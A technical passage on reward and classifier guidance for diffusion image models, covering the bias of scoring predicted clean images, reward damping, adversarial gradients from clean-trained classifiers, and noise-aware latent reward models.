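Even with a perfect diffusion model, the predicted clean image x̂_0 may be unlike anything in the scorer's training data, because it is an average of the clean images that x_t could have come from. If x_t could have come from a face looking left or a face looking right, x̂_0 superimposes the two. When there are many possible images, the details that differ between them blur away.

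Fine detail disappears first. For Gaussian data, a pattern with standard deviation s keeps this share of its normal contrast in the predicted clean image:

√(ᾱ_t·s² / (ᾱ_t·s² + σ_t²))

At step 500, the share is 95% for a pattern with s = 10, 28% for s = 1 and 3% for s = 0.1. In photographs, the patterns with the largest standard deviations are coarse ones that cover many pixels, such as the brightness of the sky against the ground. The predicted image therefore has roughly the right layout but almost no texture.

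Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, used the prompt "A kangaroo in a field" to compare Stable Diffusion's one-step predictions at several noise levels with the image it produced in 50 steps. At high noise the predictions were inaccurate, so the scorer's gradient is for improving an image that the sampler will not produce.

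How much this matters depends on what the scorer measures. Vaeth and colleagues found that their clean-trained classifier for the label "female" recovered high accuracy on noisy faces once it received the predicted clean image, presumably because a blurred face still contains enough information for that label. Distinguishing species of birds or models of aircraft depends more on detail. Wallace and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion toward such classes with clean-trained classifiers and compared the images with real ones:

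| Classes | Change in FID, scoring the one-step prediction | Change in FID, scoring the finished image |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | +6.1% | −3.2% |
| Dogs | +0.27% | −5.3% |
| Aircraft | +13.7% | −0.4% |

The changes are relative to Stable Diffusion without a scorer, so guidance with the one-step prediction made the images worse in all three cases. In other experiments, with different scorers and settings, it improved FID. The method in the last column runs the whole sampler, scores the finished image and adjusts the starting noise. An ordinary implementation would need almost a terabyte of memory for 50 steps, so Wallace and colleagues used a reversible sampler that can reconstruct its intermediate results. Their method also averages gradients over successive updates and over 16 crops of the image, which may account for some of its advantage.

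### The reward of an average

A scorer that handled blurry images perfectly would still give the wrong guidance, because r(x̂_0) is not the value function. The size of this error is easiest to see by writing exact guidance in a different form. Hen and colleagues prove that, when the sampler has to match a measurement y, the exact guidance term is (√ᾱ_t/σ_t²)·(E[x_0 | x_t, y] − E[x_0 | x_t]). The same derivation works for a reward:

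∇V_t(x_t) = (√ᾱ_t/σ_t²)·(E_λ[x_0 | x_t] − x̂_0)

E_λ is the average clean image after weighting each possible x_0 by exp(λ·r(x_0)). Exact guidance is therefore proportional to how much this weighting shifts the average.

Take data consisting of a single number, and let the clean values that could lie behind x_t be Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The reward is −(x − a)², so the best possible value is a. After weighting, the values are still Gaussian, and their mean has moved from m toward a by

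[2λv / (1 + 2λv)]·(a − m)

This is always less than the full distance to a. Scoring the predicted clean image means plugging m into the reward. The gradient of λ·r at m is 2λ·(a − m), and the Jacobian multiplies it by √ᾱ_t·v/σ_t². In the same units, this plug-in gradient corresponds to moving the average by

2λv·(a − m)

It points the right way but is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv.

With λ = 5 and v = 0.9, exact guidance corresponds to moving the average 90% of the way to a, while the plug-in gradient corresponds to moving it nine times the distance to a, ten times as far as it should. With v = 0.01, the moves are 9.1% and 10% of the distance, which differ by a factor of 1.1. If the data have variance 1, then v equals σ_t², so these cases occur at about step 475 and step 27 of the linear schedule. The error is therefore large while the sampler forms the coarse structure of the image and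 almost disappears by the time it fills in the detail.

The plug-in gradient overshoots because it uses the reward's slope at m throughout, while this reward flattens out as x approaches a. The plug-in gradient is exact for a linear reward with Gaussian data, and too weak for a reward that gets steeper as it rises. So the method over-optimizes near a peak, which is where guidance steers samples.

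Training the scorer on noisy images does not necessarily remove the error. A noise-aware scorer trained by least squares converges to the average reward given x_t, which in this example is −(m − a)² − v. Since v is the same for every x_t, the gradient of this average equals the plug-in gradient. Avoiding the error requires correcting the guidance scale or training a network to learn V_t itself.

### Over-optimizing a flawless reward

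The formulas that Dandapanthula and Boffi derived for Gaussian data give the effect of this error over a complete sampling run. On such data, their single-sample shortcut has on average the same gradient as the plug-in method, and the randomness cancels out over many small steps. Let q be λ times the variance of the data. The fraction of the distance to a that the mean of the finished samples covers is

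exact: 2q/(1 + 2q)

shortcut: √(πq)·e^(−q)·erfi(√q)

where erfi(z) = (2/√π)·∫ exp(u²) du, with u running from 0 to z. The share of the original variance that remains is

exact: 1/(1 + 2q)

shortcut: e^(−2q)

For three values of q, the formulas give:

| q | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, shortcut | Variance left, exact | Variance left, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 0.833 | 0.819 |
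| 1 | 67% | 108% | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 91% | 116% | 0.091 | 0.00005 |

With weak guidance, the shortcut is nearly right. The overshoot peaks at about 128% near q = 2.3 and then shrinks, but the loss of variance keeps getting worse. At q = 5 the variance is 2,000 times too small, so the samples are almost identical.

The reward in this example is exactly what the user wants, so the sampler has no flaw to exploit. However, the shortcut incurs a larger penalty for moving away from the original distribution, which is the other half of the objective. Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 1, with a = 2 and λ = 1. Exact guidance gives an average reward of −0.78 at a KL divergence of 1.10 from the data. The shortcut raises the average reward to −0.16 but increases the KL divergence to 2.88. Reward minus penalty is −1.88 for exact guidance and −3.04 for the shortcut. If the shortcut's samples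 were images, each would score well, but they would be too similar to each other and wouldn't look enough like the training data.

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking and argue that it comes from the approximation, not from complicated neural rewards. Their calculation can't show how much of the over-optimization in real systems is due to the approximation, because those systems also have flawed scorers.

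Lowering λ doesn't solve the problem. At q = 1, reducing λ to about 0.44 of its intended value would make the shortcut move the mean by the correct 67%, but would leave a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. Averaging over k random clean samples per step helps very little, because the result's distance from the single-sample result grows at most in proportion to √(log k). Going from 8 to 1,000 samples raises this limit by a factor of only 1.8.

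The image that the sampler would eventually produce is not a safe replacement for the average either. Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed flow map reward guidance, a 2026 method that scores this deterministic endpoint. The method removes the blur, and in the Gaussian example the mean never passes a. But the variance still shrinks exponentially as λ grows, because one endpoint contains no information about the other images that could have come from x_t.

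### When the better images are far away

The same approximation can also make guidance too weak. Dandapanthula and Boffi drew data from two Gaussians, centred on −5 and 5, with a reward of 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. With λ = 5, exact guidance should produce a positive number 99.3% of the time. The approximation did so 50.2% of the time, the same as no guidance. The reward is flat except at zero, so its gradient almost always vanishes, while the value function rises smoothly with the probability of ending at a positive number.

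Generating several samples and keeping the one with the highest reward worked much better. It gave a positive number 74.0% of the time with two samples and 93.1% with four, close to the expected 75% and 93.75%. This method uses the reward's value and doesn't depend on its gradient.

Smooth rewards can cause the same trouble. In another test, the data filled the dark squares of a checkerboard, and the reward was highest near one point. Exact guidance would have gathered the samples near that point, with a total variance of 0.46. The shortcut left them too spread out, with a total variance of 1.93, whereas in the Gaussian example they were too concentrated. An image model could plausibly show both effects at once, with too little variety among similar pictures and too little movement toward a different, better kind of picture.

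### Reward damping

Since the plug-in gradient is too strong by 1 + 2λv in the Gaussian example, the obvious correction is to divide by that factor. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. They replace λ at each step with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ·v_t)

where v_t is the variance that remains at that step. With λ = 5 this gives 0.5 at v_t = 0.9 and 4.5 at v_t = 0.01, so the guidance gets stronger as the image becomes clearer. For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, the result is exact and costs no extra computation. For a reward with two peaks, damping corrected the excessive concentration only in part.

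v_t is unknown for real images, so Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate it as if the data were Gaussian with standard deviation σ_d, which they tune by hand. They test this on FLUX.1-dev at 512×512 pixels with four images per condition, and present most of the results as pictures.

The simplest rewards show the effect of damping most clearly. One reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. For a picture of a welder, undamped guidance raised this reward by removing the welder, while damped guidance reached a high reward and kept him in the scene. Another reward measured how blue the picture was. Without damping, a picture of an artist by candlelight became a flat blue image missing the artist or the candles, and a fox lost its orange fur. With damping, the artist and the warm candlelight remained, and the blue went into the fox's sweater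 and the background.

These rewards measured blueness and brightness correctly, but the user also wants the image to match the prompt, and only the diffusion model represents that part of the goal. The failures are therefore more like the Gaussian case than like an attack on a neural scorer.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also used ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences. Undamped guidance left out an archaeologist's brush, brightened the lamps in a washed-out market without improving the rest, and failed to split a miner's scene into two halves as requested. Damped guidance did better on all three. ImageReward can have flaws of its own, so we can't tell from these pictures whether the approximation or the scorer caused the failures.

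The settings make it hard to attribute any improvement to the damping schedule itself. The damped runs used λ = 100 and, for most prompts, σ_d = 0.1. The formula then gives a λ_t that starts at 33 and stays below 50 until the noise makes up less than about 9% of the mixture, so for most of the run the schedule acts like a lower, nearly constant scale. In the market example, σ_d was 0.05, which makes λ_t at least 67, while the undamped run used 50, so the damped guidance was stronger. Dandapanthula and Boffi also rescaled every gradient to the same length, which removes the excess strength that damping is meant to correct. They report no human ratings or other held-out scores for these pictures.

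The one FLUX.1 experiment with numbers used a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, as the scorer. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward was based on the probability that the model would answer yes when asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The averages over 20 images per condition, with ranges of two standard errors, were:

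| Guidance | Probability of "yes", single image | Probability of "yes", best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 ± 0.074 | 0.904 ± 0.008 |
| One sample per step | 0.626 ± 0.104 | 0.901 ± 0.037 |
| Eight samples per step | 0.776 ± 0.070 | 0.910 ± 0.024 |
| Damped | 0.826 ± 0.029 | 0.914 ± 0.018 |

Undamped guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi also count this as reward hacking, but exploiting a scorer requires raising its score, so this looks more like a failure of guidance. Damping fixed this, though its advantage over no guidance is within the margin of error. Choosing the best of 16 images raised the score more than any form of guidance did for a single image, and with that selection all the methods scored almost the same.

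### A low loss and the wrong bird

A flawed scorer can produce a different kind of failure. Shen and colleagues' "indigo bird" run ended with a low loss but the wrong image. A ResNet-50 trained on clean images scored the predicted clean image at every step, with 100 real photographs of the class as a reference for its loss. The loss fluctuated while the noise was high, then dropped quickly.

Their theory explains why the loss drops but does not establish whether the image is right. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, each guidance step reduces the loss by at least a fixed proportion. Early in sampling, the next denoising step can change the image enough to undo this reduction. Later denoising steps are small, so the loss keeps falling. The guaranteed reduction is proportional to the square of the smallest eigenvalue of Cov[x_0 | x_t]. For real images this eigenvalue must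 be close to zero, because there are always directions in which plausible images hardly differ. The guarantee is therefore weak, and the observed loss fell much faster than it would suggest.

Shen and colleagues attribute the failed run to adversarial gradients. They show only one such run and don't report how often this happens, but the low loss at the end supports their explanation. By then almost no noise remains, so the predicted clean image is sharp and nearly the same as the finished one, and the difference between the reward of an average and the value function is close to zero. Blur and that difference may have misdirected the sampler earlier, but they can't explain why the classifier gives a low loss to a clean image of the wrong thing, which is the classifier's own error.

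## Making a clean-trained scorer usable

Scoring the predicted clean image gives a clean-trained scorer an input closer to its training data, but its gradient can still be erratic or adversarial. Several methods try to improve the guidance without retraining the scorer. Some average the gradient over altered copies of the image or over successive steps. Others rescale the gradient, or repeat each step so that the diffusion model can correct more of the errors the guidance introduces. With such changes, an ordinary image classifier has achieved a better FID than a noise-aware one.

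### Averaging over crops

Crowson's 2021 CLIP-guided program took square crops of the image at random positions and sizes, resized each one to CLIP's input size and averaged the scores. Its auxiliary losses penalized pixel values outside the valid range and large differences between neighbouring pixels. These losses make it harder for guidance to raise the score with extreme colours or grainy texture.

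Averaging over crops weakens adversarial patterns because they often depend on exact pixel positions. In the earlier example of a linear scorer with random weights, a crop that shifts the image by one pixel makes the gradient a shifted copy of the weights, which is almost at right angles to the unshifted one. The average of the gradients from 16 different shifts is about a quarter as long as each gradient. By contrast, a bird's beak should raise a good classifier's score in every crop that contains it, so its contribution remains after averaging.

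Suppose the part of the gradient specific to one crop is ten times as long as the part that all crops share. The gradient from a single crop then has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the shared direction. Averaging over 16 crops raises this to 0.37, and averaging over 100 raises it to 0.71.

The shared direction may not be meaningful, though. Averaging also preserves any pattern that raises the score in every crop, which is why attackers average gradients over transformations when they want an adversarial image to work from several angles.

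Shen and colleagues apply the same idea to the predicted clean image. At each step they make ten altered copies by shifting, resizing or recolouring the image or blanking out patches of it, and they average the gradients. In their test without a diffusion model, the averaging made the colour and shape of the target bird appear in the gradients of the ordinary ResNet-50. The copies add little time because the diffusion model takes up most of the computing time. With a CLIP scorer, ten copies lengthened each step from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds.

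Their theoretical argument is weaker. They generalize the limit on the slope of a loss averaged over Gaussian noise to other kinds of random change. But the proof covers only random values added to the pixels, drawn from a smooth density over all possible images, so it doesn't cover shifting or recolouring a picture. Even for Gaussian noise, the general formula gives a looser limit, about 111·C/σ for 12,288 inputs, compared with the earlier 0.80·C/σ.

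### Choosing the length of the push

Shen and colleagues also change how far each guidance step moves the image. They adapt the Polyak step size, a rule from optimization. If a loss ℓ has gradient g and lowest possible value ℓ*, the rule moves the input by

−(ℓ − ℓ*)/‖g‖² · g

If the loss falls in a straight line, this step reaches the minimum exactly. Shen and colleagues replace the gap ℓ − ℓ* with the length of the diffusion model's noise prediction, times a constant η. The push then has length η·‖ε̂‖/‖g‖, so it is longer when the gradient is weaker. The rule doesn't change the push's direction, so it can't make an adversarial gradient less adversarial. Unlike the gap, the noise prediction doesn't shrink as the loss approaches its minimum, so the adapted rule doesn't tend to slow down there as the original does.

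The new step size helps when unguided samples are far from meeting the condition. In one example, the unguided diffusion model produced mostly faces turned to the right, but the condition required faces turned to the left. FreeDoM failed to turn them within 50 steps, but succeeded with the new step size.

For their main comparison, Shen and colleagues added both random alterations and the Polyak step to FreeDoM. They guided a diffusion model for faces with 1,000 conditions of each type, and an ImageNet diffusion model with captions. The baselines included LGD-MC, which averages over ten copies of the predicted image with Gaussian noise added. The table gives the distance from the requested condition followed by FID for faces, and the CLIP score for ImageNet:

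| Method | Segmentation maps | Sketches | Captions | CLIP score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidance | 2247.2 / 39.91 | 52.15 / 47.20 | 12.08 / 44.27 | 25.7 |
| LGD-MC | 2088.5 / 38.99 | 49.46 / 54.47 | 11.84 / 41.74 | 24.3 |
| FreeDoM | 1657.0 / 38.65 | 34.21 / 52.18 | 11.17 / 46.13 | 25.9 |
| MPGD with autoencoder | 1976.0 / 39.81 | 37.23 / 54.18 | 10.78 / 42.45 | 25.1 |
| FreeDoM with alterations and Polyak step | 1575.7 / 33.31 | 30.41 / 41.26 | 10.72 / 41.25 | 27.7 |

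The distances come from the same networks that guided the faces, so they can't show whether the images exploited those networks. FID can at least partly detect exploitation, and it improved in all three face tasks. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues guided the images with CLIP-B/16 and scored them with the larger CLIP-L/14 to reduce the risk of rewarding adversarial images. The rise in the CLIP-L/14 score from 25.9 to 27.7 is therefore better evidence than a rise in the guiding model's own score. But, as in GLIDE's evaluation, adversarial patterns could have transferred between the two CLIP models.

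In their human motion experiments, unlike their image experiments, Shen and colleagues tested the Polyak step without the random alterations. The loss there is a formula, not a neural network, so there are no adversarial gradients to fix. For the prompt "the person is jogging", the Polyak step reduced the squared distance to the target from FreeDoM's 34.95 to 2.93, and the penalty for hitting obstacles from 7.83 to 1.15. A better step length can therefore improve guidance a great deal on its own, and it may account for much of the gain on images too. Shen and colleagues conclude that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

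### Adding noise back and repeating the step

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) applied segmentation networks, face recognizers and object detectors to the predicted clean image. The results often had artifacts. Lowering the guidance scale didn't solve the problem, because for complex scorers sometimes no scale gave both a natural picture and a good match.

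They therefore repeat each step several times. After the sampler has moved from x_t to x_{t−1}, it adds just enough new noise to return to the previous noise level:

x_t′ = √(ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1})·x_{t−1} + √(1 − ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1})·ε′

It then takes the guided step again from x_t′. Bansal and colleagues used between 2 and 10 rounds per step, depending on the scorer.

When the steps are small, one round changes x_t by roughly β_t·(∇log p(x_t) + guidance), plus noise with variance 2β_t. This is a step of Langevin dynamics, a standard way to sample from a distribution using only the gradient of its log-density. More rounds bring x_t closer to the distribution that the diffusion model and the scorer define together. They correct errors caused by the sampler moving on too quickly, but not the scorer's own errors, which are part of that distribution.

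The diffusion model's part of the update does remove some unnatural patterns. For Gaussian data, if a pattern has standard deviation s in clean images, one round shrinks an unwanted deviation in it by a share of about

β_t / (ᾱ_t·s² + σ_t²)

At step 500 of the standard schedule, the shrinkage is about 1% whether s is 1 or 0.01, so common and rare patterns shrink equally. At step 10, the shrinkage is 14% for s = 0.01 and only 0.03% for s = 1. By this calculation, re-noising can single out patterns that real images hardly ever contain, but only near the end of sampling.

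In *FreeDoM*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead use re-noising only in the middle of the run. They found that faces didn't need it, but that on ImageNet, guidance toward the prompt "orange" often produced unrelated pictures without it. They argue that a diffusion model trained on more varied images can more easily move away from the direction the scorer favours. Early in sampling, the predicted image is too blurry for guidance to do much, and late in sampling it hardly changes, so they repeat only the middle steps, when most of the content appears. This addresses images that ignore the prompt, but provides little evidence about fine adversarial patterns. It also saves time. FreeDoM took about 84 seconds for a 512×512-pixel image, compared with about 40 minutes for Universal Guidance on the same type of graphics card.

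Shen and colleagues give a proof that every round brings the distribution of x_t closer to the correct one. But the guaranteed improvement is negligible for images. For a 64×64-pixel image at step 500, their formula guarantees a reduction in distance of less than one part in 10^200,000 per round. Any practical benefit must come from the diffusion model doing much better than this worst case.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, measured the benefit of re-noising with an off-the-shelf ResNet on 128×128-pixel ImageNet. One, two and three rounds per step gave FIDs of 7.17, 7.06 and 7.14, while computing time rose from 14.1 to 18.0 GPU-hours. Their diffusion model already received the class label, so it needed little help with content, which is what Yu and colleagues use re-noising for.

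Bansal and colleagues add a second technique, backward guidance, for scorers that still have too little effect. It takes several gradient steps directly on the predicted clean image, then changes the noise prediction so that the sampler moves toward the altered image. With an object detector and an ImageNet diffusion model, ordinary guidance produced objects of the wrong kind, position or size, and adding backward guidance corrected this. However, backward guidance skips the denoiser's Jacobian, and repeated gradient steps on a scorer's input can also produce an adversarial image. Bansal and colleagues show example pictures but report no held-out scores.

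### Averaging over successive steps

Vaeth and colleagues average the guidance over time. Their moving average replaces the gradient g at each step with

ν_t = β·ν_previous + (1 − β)·g

where β is usually 0.9 or 0.99 and has nothing to do with the noise variance β_t. If the gradient consists of a steady part and a part that points in a new random direction at every step, the average eventually keeps the steady part in full. The random part shrinks to 23% of its length for β = 0.9 and 7% for β = 0.99.

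The average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately omit the usual correction for this. With β = 0.99, a constant gradient reaches only about 10% of its full strength after 10 steps and 63% after 100. Guidance is therefore weak in the early steps, while the predicted image is still unreliable.

They tested this with clean-trained classifiers that scored the predicted clean image, using 50,176 images per setting. On CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels, the moving average with β = 0.99 gave the best class FID (FID measured against real images of the target class only), 13.9, which was better than the noise-aware classifier's best result. On sports balls, the class FID fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5. Adam, which had greatly improved guidance in the group's earlier sports-ball experiments, did less well here, and its FID worsened faster as the guidance scale increased. Adam divides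 the averaged gradient by its recent size, which can amplify differences between steps.

These results show that a clean-trained classifier can match a noise-aware one of the same architecture on the quality of images from the target class. They give less evidence about whether the guided images exploit the classifier. On 256×256-pixel faces, the classifier labelled over 99% of the guided images "female", but it was also the classifier that had guided them. Male faces had changed only slightly, toward features that, according to Vaeth and colleagues, the classifier associates with female faces. The class FID, computed on 1,024 images, improved by 7.5, so the changes were probably not just adversarial patterns.

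A moving average can't remove an adversarial direction that stays the same from step to step. The linear scorer has the same gradient at every step, so averaging doesn't change that gradient. Attackers also use momentum, which is a moving average of gradients, to strengthen their attacks.

### Sharper predicted images and clipped gradients

Shi and Fu (2025), in *ExpertGen*, use a consistency model to improve the scorer's input. Such a model learns to predict the same finished image from different noise levels, so its one-step predictions become sharp much earlier in sampling. In a test with 100 faces from each model, its predictions 30% of the way through sampling had an FID comparable to an ordinary diffusion model's at 70%. Each prediction is still only a single image, like the endpoint in flow map reward guidance.

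ExpertGen also delays guidance. For the first fifth of the noise schedule, only a text prompt describing the desired face steers the image. After that, the method clips every value of the scorer's gradient to between −0.0005 and 0.0005. At a guidance scale of 200, this limits guidance to changing each value in the noise prediction by at most 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

Clipping made a large difference on SDXL, a text-to-image model. A prompt alone produced the requested facial attribute in 72.0% of images. Adding guidance without clipping lowered this to 70.3%, and adding it with clipping raised it to 85.3%. A separate measure of face quality was 4.99 with the prompt alone, 4.00 with unclipped guidance, and 4.98 with clipped guidance.

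Shi and Fu checked for exploitation with two face recognition networks that had not guided the images. The guided faces had an average similarity to the target person of 0.594 on the guiding network, and 0.473 and 0.516 on the other two. With a prompt alone, all three scores were 0.02 or less, so most of the gain also appeared on the other networks. With Universal Guidance, which had a weaker effect, the score was 0.181 on the guiding network, and 0.171 and 0.193 on the others. The guiding network's score was higher than both others only with the stronger guidance, which is consistent with mild exploitation. This evidence is only suggestive, because similarity scores from different networks don't share an exact scale.

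### The case against training on noise

Ma and colleagues argue that training a classifier on noise is often unnecessary and may be harmful at high noise levels. To support this, they compared an off-the-shelf ResNet with Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier, which took more than 200 GPU-hours to train, using each to guide the same class-conditional diffusion model for 250 steps.

They judged the classifiers partly by calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To compute the calibration error, they sorted images into groups by the classifier's confidence. For each group m, they compared the share of correct answers with the average confidence:

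Σ_m (n_m/n)·|accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of images in the group and n the total. If a classifier reports 80% confidence for every image but gets only 60% right, the error is 0.20. Ma and colleagues computed this error at many noise levels during sampling and averaged the results.

The noise-aware classifier was better calibrated over the last 50 steps, when little noise remains. At higher noise levels, the ResNet was better calibrated. They therefore also tried the ResNet for the first 200 steps and the noise-aware classifier for the last 50. Three of their comparisons, each based on 10,000 images, gave these results:

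| Comparison | Classifier and input | Calibration error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of classifier | Noise-aware classifier | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| Choice of classifier | ResNet | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| Choice of classifier | ResNet, then noise-aware classifier | 0.28 | 6.94 |
| Choice of input | ResNet given x_t | 0.36 | 8.61 |
| Choice of input | ResNet given the predicted clean image | 0.28 | 7.17 |
| Choice of activation | ResNet, ordinary activations | 0.34 | 7.17 |
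| Choice of activation | ResNet, smoothest activations tested | 0.07 | 6.61 |

These figures strongly support using the ResNet in practice. It needs no new training, beats the noise-aware classifier on FID, and improves further with changes that add almost no time. The combined classifier's results suggest that training on noise helps only in the last fifth of the run. This may be because a classifier has little to learn from images that are nearly all noise.

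Most image classifiers use ReLU activations, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the image can abruptly change the gradient. Ma and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(b·x))/b, without retraining the network. They took the idea from research on making adversarial examples transfer between networks. With b = 3, the slope of softplus rises gradually, never changing faster than 0.75 per unit of input. Its maximum slope is still 1, however, so the network as a whole can remain steep.

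### Why calibration matters for gradients

Exact guidance is the gradient of the true log-probability, so better probabilities should give better guidance. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this. If the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones, and both are smooth enough, the gradients of their logarithms converge too. The main step is an inequality for the error f in the probabilities. With two bounded derivatives, it has the form

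size of ∇f ≤ constant × √(size of f × size of its second derivatives)

The ripple 0.001·sin(10,000·u·x) shows why the proof needs smoothness. Its height is only 0.001, but its second derivative reaches 100,000. The square root of their product is 10, which is the ripple's steepest slope. The proof rules out such ripples by assuming that the derivatives are bounded. Trained networks may violate that assumption, which is why adversarial gradients are a problem. Another inequality in the proof holds only if the number of bounded derivatives exceeds half the number of input values. For a 128×128-pixel colour image, this requires more than 24,576 bounded derivatives, but the theorem as stated requires only more than one.

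A well-calibrated classifier can still give inaccurate probabilities for individual images. If 1,000 classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives each a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, but its gradient is zero everywhere, so it provides no guidance.

The table gives three different calibration errors, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.34, for what appears to be the same ResNet with the same input and the same FID of 7.17. This spread is as large as the difference between the ResNet and the combined classifier in the first comparison. The noise-aware classifier's error of 0.51 is further from these values, so its poorer calibration is more credible. Guidance may still have affected this measurement by changing how often the classifier assigns an image to the intended class.

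### What the better FID shows

The noise-aware classifier's FID of 8.27 looks suspiciously high. FID tends to be higher when computed from fewer images, so results from 10,000 and 50,000 images are not directly comparable. The ResNet with all of Ma and colleagues' improvements had an FID of 5.19 with 10,000 images and 2.19 or 2.36, depending on the ResNet's size, with 50,000, a difference of about 3. Adding 3 to the noise-aware classifier's published 2.97 gives about 6, well below 8.27. Adding 3 to the 5.91 obtained without any classifier gives almost 9.

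By this rough estimate, the noise-aware classifier barely helped in the 10,000-image comparison, possibly because its guidance scale was poorly chosen. With a well-tuned scale, it might have beaten the unmodified ResNet's FID of 7.17. The estimate is inconclusive because the size of FID's bias depends on the images.

The results from 50,000 images are more reliable. In these, the improved ResNets' FIDs of 2.36 and 2.19 beat those of both the noise-aware classifier (2.97) and classifier-free guidance (2.43). The conference version, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), also reports Inception Scores of 183.5 and 187.8 for the two ResNets and 182.7 for the noise-aware classifier. So by these measures, a clean-trained classifier can produce images at least as good as those from a noise-aware one.

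But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on noise. The classifiers had different architectures, and the ResNet also had smoother activations, a new guidance schedule and a changed guidance formula. Ma and colleagues didn't apply these improvements to the noise-aware classifier, which might have benefited too.

The changed formula may even make exploitation easier. Ordinary guidance follows the gradient of f_y − log Σ_i exp(f_i), where f_i is the logit for class i and y is the target class. This gradient shrinks toward zero as the classifier becomes confident of the target class. Ma and colleagues multiply the logits inside the sum by 0.5, which improved FID from 6.20 to 5.27. Half of the target logit's gradient then remains even when the classifier is confident, so guidance keeps changing the sample. If the same function is added to every logit, it no longer cancels, and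 half of its gradient enters the guidance.

FID might not reveal the resulting errors, because Inception may respond to some of the same patterns as the ResNets. Ma and colleagues report neither human ratings nor scores from an adversarially trained classifier. One of their other experiments, with the diffusion model EDM, also suggests that FID can improve even if the scorer hardly recognizes the image. They rescaled the noisy image to a total length of 1 before giving it to the ResNet. If that description is literal, a 64×64-pixel image becomes almost uniformly grey, with typical pixel values of about 0.009, yet FID still improved from 2.35 to 2.22.

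## Reward models built to read noisy latents

After GLIDE, most people who steered a diffusion model with a reward went back to scorers trained on clean images and gave them the predicted clean image. Noise-aware scorers returned in 2025 and 2026, largely because they had come to take fewer resources to build and run. Most reward models accept only pixels, so scoring the predicted clean image means passing the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and the diffusion model. A scorer that takes the noisy latent directly avoids most of this. In one comparison in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, such a scorer cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56.4 to 26.0 gigabytes.

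GLIDE's CLIP model needed billions of image-text pairs to learn to read noisy images. A newer scorer can reuse diffusion model layers that already extract useful features from noisy latents. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) add in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that latents from early in sampling resemble the noisy latents the diffusion model was trained on, even when the predicted clean image is too blurry for CLIP.

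The Latent Reward Model (LRM), an early scorer of this kind, adds a reward head to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. It scores individual sampling steps, so fine-tuning can favour good steps as well as good final images.

NoisyCLIP, from *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models*, adapts CLIP's image encoder by training it on 50,000 noisy latents from SDXL's sampling runs, each paired with the prompt that produced it. Users who generate several candidates and keep the best can use it to abandon poor ones early. This halves the computation and keeps 98% of the performance of choosing among finished images with ordinary CLIP. Its gradient isn't used to guide sampling. A training pair counts as a match even if SDXL's image doesn't fit the prompt, so with unlimited data NoisyCLIP would learn how strongly a latent indicates its prompt under SDXL, much like the implicit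 classifier in classifier-free guidance. In practice it starts from a trained CLIP model and keeps the text encoder frozen, so it probably retains much of what CLIP learned about matching images to text.

### Learning preferences from noisy latents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained a reward model called DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 pairs of images. For each pair, people had chosen the better image for a prompt. The starting point is the Thurstone model, a standard model of human choice, in which a person's impression of an image is its true reward r plus Gaussian noise with variance σ_u². The probability that people prefer image A to image B is then

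Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2σ_u²))

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function.

DiNa-LRM adds the same diffusion noise to both latents, keeps the human label, and gives the network the noise level t. Since noise hides what people based their choice on, the variance increases with t:

σ_u²(t) = k·σ²(t) + σ_u²

Liu and colleagues set k = 2 and σ_u = 0.1. They use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model with σ(t) = t, where t runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. With these settings, a reward difference of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring latent a 99.98% probability of being preferred at t = 0, 73% at t = 0.4 and 60% at t = 1.

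This doesn't force the model to be less confident at high noise, because the network receives t as an input and can spread its rewards further apart to compensate, which it partly does. On 1,000 test pairs, the average reward difference between the preferred and rejected images grew from 0.27 at t = 0.01 to 1.41 at t = 0.8. Divided by √(2σ_u²(t)), the difference fell from 1.87 to 0.87, so the model did become less confident. But the raw difference grew, whereas differences in expected reward should shrink as noise hides the image. Anyone who steered with DiNa-LRM's raw output would therefore have to rescale the gradient at each noise level.

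The training loss also affects the scale. It is 1 − √p̂, where p̂ is the predicted probability of the choice that people made. The loss can't exceed 1, so a few mislabelled pairs can't dominate training. But if people prefer an image with probability p, the loss is lowest at a prediction of

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7 this is 0.84, so even a perfectly trained model is overconfident. The model still ranks the two images correctly, so accuracy doesn't reveal the overconfidence.

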